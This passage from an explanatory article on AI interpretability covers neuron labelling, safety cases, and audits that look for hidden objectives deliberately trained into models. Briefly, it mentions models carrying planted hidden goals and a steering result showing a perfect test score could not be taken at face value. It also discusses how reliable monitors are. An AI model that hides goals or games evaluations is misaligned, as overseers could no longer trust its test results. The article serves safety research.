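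He explains many of the remaining odd combinations by watching neurons develop during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Its inputs might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron. The way a neuron is measured can give the same impression. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things until Cammarata noticed that it often fired when "boat" was about to come next. A tool that looked only at earlier words had missed this.

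*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Anthropic Fellows Shone and Dunlap, provides independent support for part of this claim. It examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fires on seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking tool and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", which is part of the tool's name and the name of the Gospel's author. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases, and their outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

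Being able to interpret individual neurons doesn't yet make the whole model interpretable. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, the researchers had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons before the model got the fact wrong. When they intervened on the neurons behind who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. Removing knowledge cleanly is also difficult. Deleting the "John" neuron, for example, would affect the model's knowledge of both hacking and the Bible. Goodfire says its numbers come from "preliminary audits" and calls its graph of a trillion-parameter model "a hand-picked slice".

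Automation makes the larger project more realistic. If a person needed five minutes to label each neuron in a model with 460,000 of them, the work would take about 19 years of full-time labour. AI agents can now do it much faster, design experiments to test the labels and investigate particular faults. Lindsey's team reports early success in using agents to find components involved in alignment problems. But if 1% of the labels were wrong, that model would have 4,600 wrong labels, and people would need a way to find the ones that mattered. Other steps would also remain, because even correct labels for every part of a model might not show how the parts behave together on inputs nobody has tried.

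### What interpretability can add to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides that claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. For a coding assistant, the main claim might be that it will not cause a serious security breach at the companies that use it. The developer could support this by arguing that the model rarely attempts anything harmful, that monitors catch most attempts, and that limited permissions keep the damage from the rest small. The argument doesn't have to show that harm is impossible, so incomplete evidence can still support it.

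Interpretability can already show that part of the argument is wrong. The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that a perfect test score could not be taken at face value, and the unlearning study showed the same for low scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. Such findings are useful even when researchers understand little else about the model.

Interpretability can also make an audit more thorough. In a blind exercise described in Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives*, one group trained a model to have a hidden objective, and three of four other teams found it. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the team that failed was the only one limited to using the model as an ordinary customer would. The other teams' access to training data was also important, and analysing that data was among the most effective methods, along with using sparse autoencoders. The exercise therefore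 supports giving auditors more access, but doesn't show how much interpretability contributed on its own.

The detection rate determines how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden harmful behaviour, and that audits never accuse a clean model. If an audit finds nothing, the remaining chance is

$$\frac{0.2 \times (1-d)}{0.2 \times (1-d) + 0.8},$$

where $d$ is the share of hidden behaviours that the audit detects. With the 40% that the auditor achieved from outputs alone, the chance falls to 13%. With the 75% that it achieved using neurons as well, it falls to about 6%. That is a real improvement, but both detection rates are for behaviours that someone planted. If the same audit found only 10% of the behaviours that arise naturally, the chance would still be about 18%, and the clean result would mean very little. A developer who relies on an audit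 in a safety case should therefore say how many known faults of a similar kind it can find.

An internal monitor can also add protection while a system is in use. Nanda, quoted by Henry, calls interpretability one of several layers of defence, worth having as long as it gives some signal and its errors differ from those of the other layers. To show that the errors differ, a safety case would need results from testing all the monitors on the same attacks.

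Interpretability cannot yet support a claim that a large model lacks a dangerous ability, has no hidden goal or will behave the same way on every input. Interpretability findings about one version of a model need new tests before they can be applied to the next, and they do not cover what an agent does through files, tools and other agents. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may "fail unexpectedly". The risk is greatest when people trust a readable explanation enough to drop another safeguard, such as limits on what an agent can access.

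An outside reviewer also needs access to the model. Anyone can examine an open model like Qwen3-32B, though the largest ones take a lot of computing power. For closed models, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same inputs and reading its activations, but he accepts that this is only a proxy. The smaller model may represent a request quite differently from the closed one. To check evidence about a closed model's internals, a regulator would need the weights, or a way to run tests on them that the developer can't influence.
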